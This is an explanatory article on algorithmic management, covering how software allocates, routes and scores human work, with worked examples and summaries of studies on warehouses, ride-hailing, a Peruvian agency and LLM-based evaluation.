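# Who directs whom when AI systems allocate, route and evaluate work

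## What it means for software to direct work, and how common it is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to instruct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. The term dates from 2015, when Lee, Kusbit, Metsky and Dabbish used it to describe how ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft managed drivers with hardly any supervisors. Comparable software now assigns orders in warehouses, draws up rotas in shops and scores staff in call centres. It ranges from fixed formulas that a clerk could work out on paper to models trained on past records.

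One of the best-documented cases is a picker's shift in an Amazon warehouse. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, a review for the European Commission's research centre, compiled the account from fieldwork in Italy and Britain that other researchers published in 2018 and 2019. The picker begins by scanning her badge with a handheld device. Amazon shelves its goods in no fixed order, a practice called chaotic storage, so she cannot learn where things are and depends on the device to find them. The screen shows an item in words and pictures, then a route to its shelf, which the software works out from the positions of the picker, the stock and other pickers who might get in the way. It also shows how long she has, usually about a minute. She scans the item and the box on her trolley, and by the time the device has confirmed that the item belongs in that box, the next item is on the screen.

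The same scans make up her record. The device counts the items she picks in an hour, and the software compares that rate with a target based on pickers' earlier rates. Managers can log in and see her rate, her breaks and the times she went to the bathroom. At one British Amazon warehouse, the software ranked everybody from highest to lowest, and human managers told the bottom tenth to speed up. At another warehouse, workers got a text message on the morning of a shift confirming or cancelling it based on their productivity the day before.

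Supervisors have a larger role in later fieldwork. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, summarises Cheon and Erickson's 2025 ethnography of Amazon's fulfilment centres. Software and supervisors both monitor workers there, and a supervisor's opinion of a worker's attitude, or of an odd-looking number, can change what happens to that worker.

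In all these accounts, software assigns a task, a person does it, the software measures the result, and the measurement shapes the next assignment. This repeated cycle is a decision loop. The picker is in several of them at once. The shortest takes about a minute and ends when her scan brings up the next item. Another sets the target. Because the target comes from past pick rates, a fast stretch by the workforce can raise the target for everyone later. A third affects her hours and her job through the ranking and the cancelled shift.

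An operator is the party that sets the ends of an activity and can correct how people or machines pursue them. An instrument is whatever an operator uses to carry out ends that the instrument did not set. On the usual description, Amazon is the operator and the software is its instrument. The people on the warehouse floor are harder to place. The picker holds the device like a tool but has no say in what it is for, and the supervisor who hurries her along is passing on a ranking that the software produced.

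### What counts as algorithmic management

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of algorithmic management, as Riso and colleagues point out, but the definitions in use overlap a good deal. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernandez-Macias and colleagues, 2022) defines it as computer-programmed procedures that coordinate labour in an organisation. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) describes it as software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers traditionally carried out.

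The word "automates" in the second wording can be confusing, because people usually use it when a machine takes over a worker's task, as when a robot fetches goods in place of a picker. In algorithmic management, a person still fetches the goods, and software does some of what her manager used to do. Nilsson and colleagues observed this change at two Swedish logistics companies, in a 2024 study that Riso and colleagues describe. Workers there used to get their picking lists from a manager and now get detailed instructions from a handheld device, but they still do the picking.

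The boundary with decision support, where the software advises and a person assigns, is less clear. Wood treats software as only assisting a manager if nothing happens unless she keeps using her own judgement, and as automating part of management if it carries on unless she chooses to step in. The same product can be used either way. Percolata, a scheduling system for retailers, predicts customer demand and can turn the prediction into a rota without help. According to the company, many store managers chose to write the rota themselves from the forecast. A list of the software a firm has bought therefore does not show whether that software is automating management or only assisting it.

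Software can direct people without machine learning. Riso and colleagues distinguish rule-based systems, which apply fixed "if-then" logic, from systems that use machine learning to find patterns and make probabilistic predictions. In Germany in 2018, the food-delivery company Foodora used a rule-based system to rank its couriers by a weighted score: 30% for weekend shifts after 8 p.m., 25% for average weekly hours, 25% for no-shows, and the rest for punctual log-ins, hourly orders and experience with the company. The score was simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet, but it determined when couriers could book shifts. The top group booked on Monday, the second on Tuesday and the third on Wednesday, by which time the shifts they wanted might have gone. Whether a system is rule-based or learned makes little difference to a courier in the third group, but rule-based systems are easier to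 audit, and the distinction also matters legally because the EU's AI Act covers only tools that meet its definition of AI.

### Six mechanisms and three levels

The most widely used account of what such software does to workers is *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020). It starts from the economist Richard Edwards's 1979 theory that employers control labour by directing, evaluating and disciplining it. For each of these three forms of control, the paper identifies two mechanisms in the research of the time, so its examples are from the 2010s.

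Software directs workers by restricting and recommending. *Restricting* means showing workers only some information or allowing them only some actions. Delivery platforms, for example, showed drivers some shifts and orders to choose from and hid the others. *Recommending* means prompting workers towards the choice the system's designer prefers. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used a machine-learning model to decide which messages volunteers should see first. In the model, the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. With messages in the new order, volunteers reached high-risk texters in 39 seconds, down from 120.

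Software evaluates workers by recording and rating. *Recording* is the continuous collection of detailed data. For example, American trucking firms logged each driver's speed, idling, braking and lane departures. *Rating* turns data or opinions into a measure of the worker. One company gave each of its contractors a single "kharma" score, which combined the views of managers, peers and clients with the contractor's record on budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to new projects.

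Employers discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. *Replacing* means removing poor performers quickly, sometimes automatically, and drawing on a large pool of substitutes. The freelancing site Upwork closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but won no work. *Rewarding* means giving high performers more work, pay or recognition, often in real time. One firm ran a basketball game for its sales staff in which a deal from a warm lead counted as a layup and one from a cold call as a jump shot. Screens around the office showed the game's progress.

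A 2025 European Commission study still based its list on these categories, adding recruitment as a separate function. In practice the mechanisms feed one another, as in the decision loop. The "kharma" score, for example, is a rating, but contractors experience it as a reward or a shorter list of projects. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline at the same time. He considers a tool that does only one of these to be partial automation of management.

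Wood then asks how much such a system needs a human manager, using a scale adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At the *conditional* level, the system alerts a manager at certain moments, for example by flagging a slow picker, and the manager has to respond and may overrule it. At the *high* level, it can run without a manager stepping in, though one still can. At the *full* level, a manager cannot step in. In 2021 Wood placed warehouses such as Amazon's nearest to the conditional level and platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo nearer to the high one. He knew of no full system and doubted that one would ever be practical without artificial general intelligence. *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory*, a later review, also classes most known systems as conditional and ride-hailing as a rare example of the high level. Riso and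 colleagues, however, cite Lippert and co-authors, who argued in 2023 that firms increasingly delegate managerial responsibilities to the software outright.

The level can be hard to establish from outside the company. Researchers widely reported that Uber's software removed low-rated drivers automatically. When former drivers from Britain brought a legal claim, Uber replied that its managers had reviewed the removals by hand, but it had still not disclosed how at the time Wood was writing. The scale also describes what a manager is able to do, which may be much more than she usually does.

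### How many workplaces use it

For years nobody could say how common this was, because the research consisted of case studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has since surveyed employers in detail. Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results, and Milanez and colleagues give them at length. In 2024 interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers, each at a different firm with 20 or more employees, in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. They asked about 15 uses of software. Four were for instructing workers, such as allocating schedules or assigning clients; seven were for monitoring them, from their working time to their tone on phone calls; and four were for evaluating them, such as setting targets or penalising poor work. A firm that provided software for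 any one of the 15 uses counted as an adopter.

By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States had adopted algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most European firms had software for instruction (69%) and monitoring (67%), but only 35% had any for evaluation. In Japan, 25% of firms had software for instruction, 32% for monitoring and 11% for evaluation. About 90% of American firms had each kind, and more than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. In every country, software that sanctions poor performance was less common than software that rewards good performance (14% compared with 23% overall).

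Managers mostly liked the tools. About 60% thought their own decisions had improved, which they attributed to more information, speed and autonomy. Still, almost two-thirds of the users had at least one worry. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by difficulty understanding the software's logic and poor protection of workers' physical and mental health (27% each). American managers tended to think the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no change or an increase.

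The 90% figure for American firms measures adoption under the OECD's broad definition, not the share of firms in which software is in charge. The definition includes collecting data about workers, even if no program then processes it, so a firm whose only tool logs working hours counts as an adopter just as Amazon does. The OECD itself attributes the high totals to the breadth of the definition. The question also covered partial automation, which includes much of what Wood would class as assistance. A manager who says that software has given her more autonomy may not be describing a system that has displaced her, although she may misjudge this.

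A share of firms is also not the same as a share of workers. Riso and colleagues compare the OECD's survey with seven others from Europe, and the numbers are much lower when the question is narrower. The table gives some of them. ESENER is a survey of workplaces by the EU's occupational safety agency, EWCS is Eurofound's survey of working conditions, and AIM-WORK is a survey of about 70,000 workers by the European Commission's research centre, which Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues reported in 2025.

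| Survey | What respondents reported | Share in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 (four EU countries) | The firm provides at least one of 15 kinds of software | 79% of firms |
| ESENER, 2024 | Machines or computers automatically allocate tasks, working time or shifts | 9% of workplaces |
| EWCS, 2024 | A computer program allocates my tasks to a large or some extent | 16% of workers |
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | An automatic system allocates my working time, roster or shifts | 24% of workers |
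| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | An automatic system allocates my tasks | 21% of workers |
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | An automatic system sets my work speed | 5% of workers |

The AIM-WORK rows are the most relevant, because the interviewers asked about systems that act "with little or no human input". By that wording, software assigns tasks or hours to roughly a fifth to a quarter of EU workers. For about one worker in twenty, a device also sets the pace, as it does for the picker. However, workers may not know whether a person or a program wrote their rota. The answers also cover only Europe, so they can't be used to check the American figure.

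### From platforms to ordinary employers

Platforms adopted algorithmic management first because their business already ran on data and an app. Drivers in the 2015 study had 15 seconds to accept a trip, and a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds of them. By 2021 Wood could list examples from retail, manufacturing, banking, hotels and call centres, though many were single cases. Riso and colleagues attribute the spread to cheaper computing and data collection, and to the pandemic, when employers wanted to coordinate and monitor people working from home. Keegan and Meijerink (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in Organizations?*, find that algorithmic management works as a complete system primarily on online labour platforms. In ordinary companies it more often supports managers within an existing hierarchy.

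Software direction is more common in financial services than in transport, according to the EWCS data: 34% of financial services workers said that a program allocates their tasks and 35% that one monitors their performance, against 25% and 31% in transport. Clerical workers and machine operators report more of it than managers and professionals do. It is less certain that the practice is still spreading than the literature tends to assume. The EU's safety agency asked workers in 2022 and 2025 whether their organisation used digital technology to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically. The share who said yes went from 30% to 27%, though the second round added web interviews to the telephone ones. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used AIM-WORK answers from all 27 member states to compare one practice with another. Workers whose tasks or pace were set by software reported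 the clearest loss of discretion and the most intense work, and those exposed to several practices at once tended to report worse conditions. The comparison cannot establish cause and effect, since employers may well install such software first in jobs that already left little room for choice.

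## Allocation and routing: choosing who does what next

Allocation means deciding which person gets which task, shift or case. Routing means deciding the order in which work moves between people and systems, and the path it takes. The Amazon picker's device does both, since it assigns her an item that another picker could have fetched and then gives her a route to its shelf. Most allocation systems follow the same steps, whether they assign parcels, taxi rides or legal files. A repair company with three technicians can illustrate these steps.

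The company's software starts with *inputs*: the open jobs, the technicians on duty, where they are and what each of them can repair. From these it makes *predictions*, such as how many minutes each technician needs to reach each job. A shop's scheduling software would predict customer demand instead. The software also has an *objective*, which is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize, and *constraints*, which rule out some assignments, such as giving one person two jobs at once. It searches for the *assignment* that best meets the objective within the constraints, then sends each technician a job. It keeps a *record* of how long the trips took and uses it to correct the predictions for the next round.

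### Three technicians and three jobs

Suppose the technicians are Ana, Ben and Cho, and the software predicts these travel times in minutes:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Cho | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Job 1 is the nearest job for all three, and Ana is the closest to it. A dispatcher who dealt with the jobs one at a time would probably send her there. With three people and three jobs there are only six possible assignments, though, so it is easy to check them all:

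| Ana | Ben | Cho | Total minutes | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Job 1 | Job 3 | Job 2 | 25 | 12 |
| Job 2 | Job 1 | Job 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 1 | 25 | 12 |
| Job 3 | Job 1 | Job 2 | 23 | 9 |
| Job 3 | Job 2 | Job 1 | 24 | 9 |

If the software minimizes total time, it chooses the assignment that takes 21 minutes. It sends Ana to job 2, even though nobody could reach job 1 faster than she could. This takes her two minutes longer, but it lets Ben take job 1, which saves him three minutes.

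Suppose the company now decides that no customer should wait too long, and changes the objective to minimizing the longest trip. Two possible assignments cut the longest trip from 10 minutes to 9, and the software picks the one with the smaller total, 23 minutes. Ben keeps job 1, but Ana now goes to job 3 and Cho to job 2. Whoever changed the objective redirected Ana and Cho, possibly without knowing their names, even though nobody gave either of them a new order.

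The person who sets the objective directs workers by choosing what the system counts, without telling them where to go as a traditional dispatcher would. Ana sees only "job 3" on her screen, so she can't tell whether the company has changed its priorities or the traffic has got worse.

People can also change who gets which job through other parts of the system. If the company bars Cho from job 3, the smallest total becomes 23 minutes and everyone gets the same job as under the "longest trip" objective. If the software instead cuts its prediction of Ana's travel time to job 1 from four minutes to two, she gets job 1 after all and Ben moves to job 2. The company can check that prediction against Ana's actual travel time, but somebody still has to decide whether the total or the longest trip should matter more, because travel records can't settle that.

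### How Lyft matches drivers with riders

Ride-hailing companies solve the same problem every few seconds with far more people. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, explain the system the company rolled out in 2021.

The software first gathers all waiting riders and available drivers into a batch and discards some possible pairs to keep the problem manageable. It gives each remaining pair a weight, a number for how good that match would be. Then it looks for the set of matches with the largest total weight, with at most one rider per driver and one driver per rider. It can't list every assignment the way the table above does, because 20 drivers and 20 riders already allow more than two quintillion. Techniques such as the Hungarian method find the best assignment without listing them all.

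Matching in batches avoids some bad matches. In an example from the Lyft team, a rider requests a trip when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two. Software that always sends the closest driver sends B. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is taken, so A has to go, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If the software had considered both riders together, it would have sent A to the first and B to the second, for a total of eight minutes. The problem gets worse when few drivers are free. The closest one may then be far away, and long pickups tie up drivers and leave even fewer free, a spiral that researchers call a wild goose chase.

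Lyft can set the weights to suit whatever objective it has, such as short pickup times. In the 2021 system the software works them out with reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program improves its decisions using feedback on earlier ones. It estimates how much a driver at a particular place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225. The weight of a trip is then

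*r* + (1 − *p*)(*γ*<sup>*d*</sup>*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)),

where *r* is the expected fare, *p* is the chance of a cancellation, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the estimates for where the driver is now and for the destination, *d* is the length of the trip, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less.

Ignoring cancellations and discounting, suppose a driver is in a place with an estimate of $100. A $20 trip to a place with an estimate of $90 has a weight of $10. A $15 trip to a place with an estimate of $110 has a weight of $25, so the software favours the lower-fare trip. After each round, it compares the fare and the new location with its prediction and adjusts the estimates slightly. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's and later came back down. People at Lyft had decided that the software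 should maximise drivers' long-term earnings, but no one there had to decide that drivers were now more valuable in Miami, because the software estimated that from the data.

Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off across whole regions for hours at a time. With the system on, requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13% and riders cancelled 3% less often. The company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a learned dispatch system at the Chinese company DiDi raised total driver income by over 1.3% in tests. These are the companies' own figures, and they are totals. As with the technicians, the total can improve while some people end up worse off.

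Lyft got these results without a budget for relocating drivers. It also pays drivers to move to where riders need them, but the new matching software moved them by choosing which trips to offer. A driver could end up at the airport because the software predicted a shortage of cars there, but she would have seen only a trip request from a passenger going to the airport.

### Orders, defaults, menus and incentives

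Offering a driver a bonus to go to the airport is a different method of directing them from giving them a trip that happens to end there. It helps to distinguish four such methods. An *order* names a task and attaches a penalty to refusing it. A *default* is what happens, or what everybody expects to happen, unless someone chooses otherwise. A *restricted menu* lets people choose only from the options the software shows them. An *incentive* leaves the choice open and changes what the options pay.

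*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) provides the best early evidence on how allocation works in ride-hailing, based on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities. The drivers were independent contractors who decided when to work. Once they had turned on the app, it sent them one trip at a time, and they had seconds to accept. They could refuse only by letting the time run out. On paper, each request was a menu with a single option rather than a default, because a driver who did nothing didn't get the trip.

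But every request a driver declined or missed lowered her acceptance rate. A low rate could lead the company to review or deactivate her account, while a high one sometimes qualified her for guaranteed hourly pay. The threat of deactivation made the single option she was shown close to an order. The screen added to the pressure by zooming in so far on the pickup point that a driver who didn't know the area could hardly tell in time whether she wanted to go there. All refusals counted equally, including those of women who turned down men without profile pictures at night for their own safety.

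Surge pricing, which raises fares in areas with many riders and few drivers, was purely an incentive, and it worked much less well. More than half of the drivers said it did not influence them. Surge areas sometimes appeared and disappeared within seconds, and a driver who reached one might still get a request from outside it at the normal fare. One interviewee also drove a taxi, and that company's system showed him every open request and let him pick. He preferred this because he had learned where the airport trips came from on a Thursday afternoon and could plan around them. Most of the others didn't ask for so much control. Lee and colleagues suggest that the freedom to choose their hours made up for having less control, or that they had never used a system that offered more.

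The apps in those interviews date from 2014. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers from the same decade, similarly concluded that the company had "significant indirect control" over how drivers worked, largely because it knew things they didn't. Dispatch has probably become harder for drivers to predict since then. In 2014 Uber told drivers that the closest driver got the request. That explanation was incomplete, but drivers could use it. Some who wanted a break parked between other drivers so that no requests would reach them. To do the same with Lyft's later system, a driver would need to know the software's current estimates for every part of the city.

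In shift scheduling, one output can direct different people in different ways. If a program writes a shop's rota and the manager may edit it, the rota is a default for the manager but an order for a shop assistant who would get into trouble for missing a shift. Foodora's ranking of its couriers combined a restricted menu with an incentive. The lowest group could choose only from leftover shifts, and couriers moved up by working late at weekends.

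These examples suggest asking, about each person a system affects, what happens if she does nothing and what happens if she says no. The answers often depend little on the technology. The companies could have turned the 2014 trip requests into real offers without changing the matching software, if they had stopped counting refusals.

### Does it matter whether a person or a program assigns the work?

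*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment that tested whether workers respond differently to the same assignments when they think a program chose them. It ran for 15 days in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where pickers work through lists of about 20 items (UCLA Anderson Review, *Startling Productivity Leap*). The pickers care who gets which list because some lists have heavier items or require more walking (McGill Delve, *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*).

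The researchers randomly divided 50 pickers into two groups. Half scanned a bar code and got a list that appeared to come from an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a human distributor who appeared to have a say in who did what, but was in fact following the same algorithm (Olin Blog, 2021). The workers did not know this or the purpose of the experiment. The researchers kept the lists equally difficult for both groups, and everyone picked items the same way, using a list on a handheld device.

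Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. They also picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently, with the lower figure adjusted for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the workload. The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. A second field experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. The gain was larger among workers who cared more about how difficult their lists were, which fits Bai and colleagues' explanation that people work harder when they don't suspect favouritism.

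The experiment had only 25 people in each group, and only one group dealt with a person several times a day, which might affect speed for reasons other than fairness. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) says that findings on productivity under AI management are mixed, partly because such management is hard to imitate realistically in a laboratory. Studies that find gains tend to involve workers who value consistency and expect a human manager to be biased.

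The Alibaba result doesn't show whether algorithms assign work *better*, because the assignments were the same in both groups. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment on that question, run from August to December 2023 at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency's legal analysts prepare sanctions against companies that break environmental rules, and the agency has to drop cases that expire before they are finished. Software drew up a list of cases for each analyst, accounting for complexity and urgency and keeping workloads even. Fifty-six analysts, chosen at random, received these lists. For the other 39, the agency deleted the software's lists and had managers distribute the same cases as they thought best.

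By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the software assigned. After adjusting for differences between the cases and between the analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that software assignment lowered the completion rate by about five percentage points. The evidence is only moderately strong. If the software made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time, and with fewer adjustments the estimate is smaller and could easily be due to chance. They found no evidence in fines or appeals that either method led to better legal work.

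The gap probably arose because managers knew their staff. When managers assigned the cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex one. That difference nearly vanished under the software, and the delays were concentrated in the complex cases. The software's predicted times depended on the case and not on the person handling it. In the technician example, Ana, Ben and Cho would have identical rows of numbers, so every assignment would have the same total and the software would have no basis for choosing one person over another. The software could hardly have predicted individual times for 34 of the analysts, because the agency ran it in June, before hiring them.

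A better-informed system might therefore close the gap. The managers may also have had an unusually easy job. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that the managers assigned cases to only some of the analysts, so they could think harder about each one.

The experiment also tested suggested completion dates, which the software calculated and the agency displayed for a random selection of cases. Analysts could ignore the dates, which made them a kind of default for the sequence of work rather than an order. Cases with a date were about four percentage points more likely to be finished on time. Almost all of this gain came from cases that managers had assigned, and some of it may have come from analysts putting dated cases ahead of undated ones. Still, results were best when managers assigned the cases and the software suggested completion dates.

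Pickers' lists are largely interchangeable, so a manager who distributes them can add little special knowledge and may be suspected of favouritism. Legal cases and lawyers both vary. The two experiments are compatible if software is good at assigning interchangeable tasks and bad at assigning varied ones, at least until someone gives it the information that managers know but have not written down.

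### When software advises and when it assigns

Min Kyung Lee, who led the 2015 interviews with drivers, returned to the subject with two colleagues in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026). They interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and lending, and five had jobs that the study groups as management, including two crew members at a chain, a supply chain analyst and a recruiting director. The study defined AI broadly and included rule-based software.

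The doctors' systems suggested diagnoses or marked something odd on a scan, and the doctor decided. The doctors wanted help checking this advice, including when the system was likely to be wrong, what had led to its suggestion, and which alternatives it had evaluated. Experienced doctors wanted brief explanations, while those in training needed fuller ones they could learn from.

A system assigned the chain's crew members to stations. One of them wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. He guessed that the system put faster workers there, but had no way to find out. Explaining any single assignment would not have helped workers like him much. They needed to see the rules and the pattern of assignments over weeks, and to be able to challenge them collectively. He also missed talking to managers and other workers. When a person wrote the assignments, staff could ask questions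 or negotiate an exception, but those conversations had become rarer.

In banking, the software decided whether a customer got a loan, and the employee had to explain the decision. These employees wanted reasons they could pass on and advice on what the customer could change.

| | When AI advises | When AI assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Helps workers check the advice against their own reasoning | Helps workers question patterns over time |
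| Control | Adjusts the support to the worker's expertise | Lets workers challenge the allocation rules and the use of data |
| Accountability | The worker decides and answers for the outcome | The worker complies with outcomes that the system shaped |
| Communication | Supports expert reasoning and learning | Keeps up the contact through which workers learn and coordinate |

Whether a system advises or assigns depends on the workplace as well as the software. The recruiting director's system only made recommendations, but Lee, Lee and Mutlu grouped it with systems that assign because his team usually followed it and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Overruling a suggested diagnosis is a normal part of a doctor's job, whereas the recruiting director, like the drivers who received trip requests in 2014, faced a default that was harder to reject than to accept.

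The supply chain analyst, by contrast, was frustrated with people who ignored the system, because "it breaks everything for everyone else." The technicians' example supports him to some extent. If Ana drives to job 1 because it is closest, Ben has to go somewhere else, and the total rises from 21 minutes to at least 22. Ana can see only her own trip, so the instruction to drive past the nearest job looks like a mistake to her.

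The study had 16 participants, so it can describe these needs but can't measure how common they are. Each type of system also came from a different line of work, with all the advice going to doctors and all the assigning taking place in the management group. Doctors have more status and protection than a 23-year-old crew member at a chain, so they might well have asked for different things even if both had used the same software.

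## Evaluation: how scores steer the people scored

Evaluation means scoring a person's work in a way that affects their later tasks, pay or employment. It directs people through the consequences of work they have already done. Foodora's ranking rewarded couriers who rode late at weekends, so the company didn't have to order them to.

Monitoring only records what people do. An Amazon picker's hourly count starts as monitoring and becomes evaluation when managers use it to decide whom to hurry. An employer can start using records this way without installing anything new, and workers who don't know which records are used to evaluate them may act as though all of them are.

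### A call centre's score

Suppose a call centre scores its agents every week, giving 80% weight to the number of calls they close and 20% to the number of problems they solve. Dana closes 50 calls and solves 30 problems, so her score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46. Eli closes 35 calls and solves 33 problems, so his score is 34.6.

If each call is about one problem, Eli has left two callers without a solution and Dana has left 20. Some of Dana's callers will call back, and the formula will count each repeat call as extra output for whoever closes it.

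The centre rewards high scores with easier calls, so in the second week Dana gets more of the simple ones and Eli gets more of the difficult ones:

| | Calls closed | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, week 1 | 50 | 30 | 46 |
| Eli, week 1 | 35 | 33 | 34.6 |
| Dana, week 2 | 60 | 36 | 55.2 |
| Eli, week 2 | 30 | 27 | 29.4 |

The gap has grown from 11.4 points to 25.8, although neither agent has become more skilled or worked harder. It grew because the first score changed which calls each agent received, and those calls changed the second score. A manager who saw only the second week would probably conclude that Eli was struggling. To separate the agents' performance from the effect of their calls, the centre could compare each agent with the average result on the same type of call. It could also distribute some calls at random and score only those.

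Neither correction would help the centre decide what the weights should be, because the call records can't show how much a solved problem is worth compared with a closed call. If the centre reversed the weights in the first week, Dana would still lead by 34 to 33.4. Eli would come first only if closed calls counted for less than a sixth of the score.

Eli can also change how he works. Say that in half an hour he can either solve one difficult problem or get three callers off the line without solving anything. The solved problem earns him one point, 0.8 for closing the call and 0.2 for the solution, while the three unsolved calls earn 2.4. If he wants easier calls next week, he should stop working on difficult problems, although nobody at the centre has told him to.

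### Why effort moves to what the employer measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks. She chooses the amounts *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> that maximize

*b*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> − *C*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>),

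where *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards for a unit of effort on each task and *C* is what the effort costs her in time and fatigue. If the tasks compete for the same hours, more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. An increase in *b*<sub>1</sub> then raises *e*<sub>1</sub> and lowers *e*<sub>2</sub>, even though the reward for the second task hasn't changed. If she cares only about her total effort and not how she divides it, she puts all of it into whichever task pays more.

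An employer who can measure only one of two valuable tasks should therefore reward that task less strongly than if it stood alone. A fixed wage can even be the best choice, provided that workers will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

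Software has made some work much easier to measure than other work. A phone system can count closed calls with almost no effort, but finding out whether a problem is solved may mean contacting the customer again. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might narrow this gap. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) points out that they can assess the tone and content of documents and call transcripts, but the paper's experiment suggests that workers' effort can still shift.

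In November 2024, researchers paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and the writers knew that the evaluator would look for interest, effort and accuracy. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. The researchers told about half the writers, chosen at random, that a graduate student would judge their captions, and told the others that ChatGPT would. The criteria were identical, and neither group knew about the other.

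The writers with an AI evaluator wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). When Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, the captions written for ChatGPT were slightly worse, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on whether doctoral students or a language model graded them.

Because the experimenters assigned the evaluators at random, the evaluator caused the differences in length and time. The quality result compares captions of equal length, but the choice of evaluator also affected length, so an employer can't infer from it whether the average caption got worse. Both groups worked under the same stated criteria and differed only in who they thought would apply them, so the experiment doesn't directly test the multitask model. Expecting ChatGPT to be generous wouldn't by itself explain the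 writers' behavior, because each caption competed only with others that the same evaluator had graded.

The AI group was also about twice as likely to use outside help, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. Almog and colleagues inferred this mainly from whether writers pasted in text. Captions written with help tended to be better, so outside help can't explain the drop in quality.

### The case for automated scoring

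Automated evaluation is cheap. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and a day of programming to have ChatGPT grade every caption. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to do the same job, at a total cost of $6,480. A company can also keep a model fixed so that it grades everyone's work by the same standard, whereas two managers might disagree about the same worker, and one manager might be harsher at the end of a long day.

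People also have reasons to distort ratings. In a 2024 experiment with online workers, Kusterer and Sliwka showed that human raters were substantially more lenient when they knew a rating would determine a bonus. Software has no office friendships that could influence its ratings. The Alibaba pickers also saw a machine as fairer, although it assigned their work rather than scoring it.

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, participants had ten minutes at a time to make an iron pickaxe in a customised version of Minecraft. After each attempt, an on-screen manager evaluated them and paid a wage based on the evaluation. Those with an AI manager tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. This shows that participants accepted the evaluations, but not that the evaluations were accurate.

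Language models can have the same faults as human raters. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026) tested them on chief executives, job applications and the work from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment. In one test, a model was told to give the lowest rating to chief executives in the bottom 20% by performance, but it gave that rating to only about 0.2% of them. When the model rated them in groups of five, the figure rose only to 0.8%. With job applications, the model came quite close to a set distribution of ratings when it was given five in one prompt. A company may therefore be able to correct the leniency for some kinds of work, but it would have to check, because high ratings for nearly everyone are useless for deciding who needs help, even if they are consistent.

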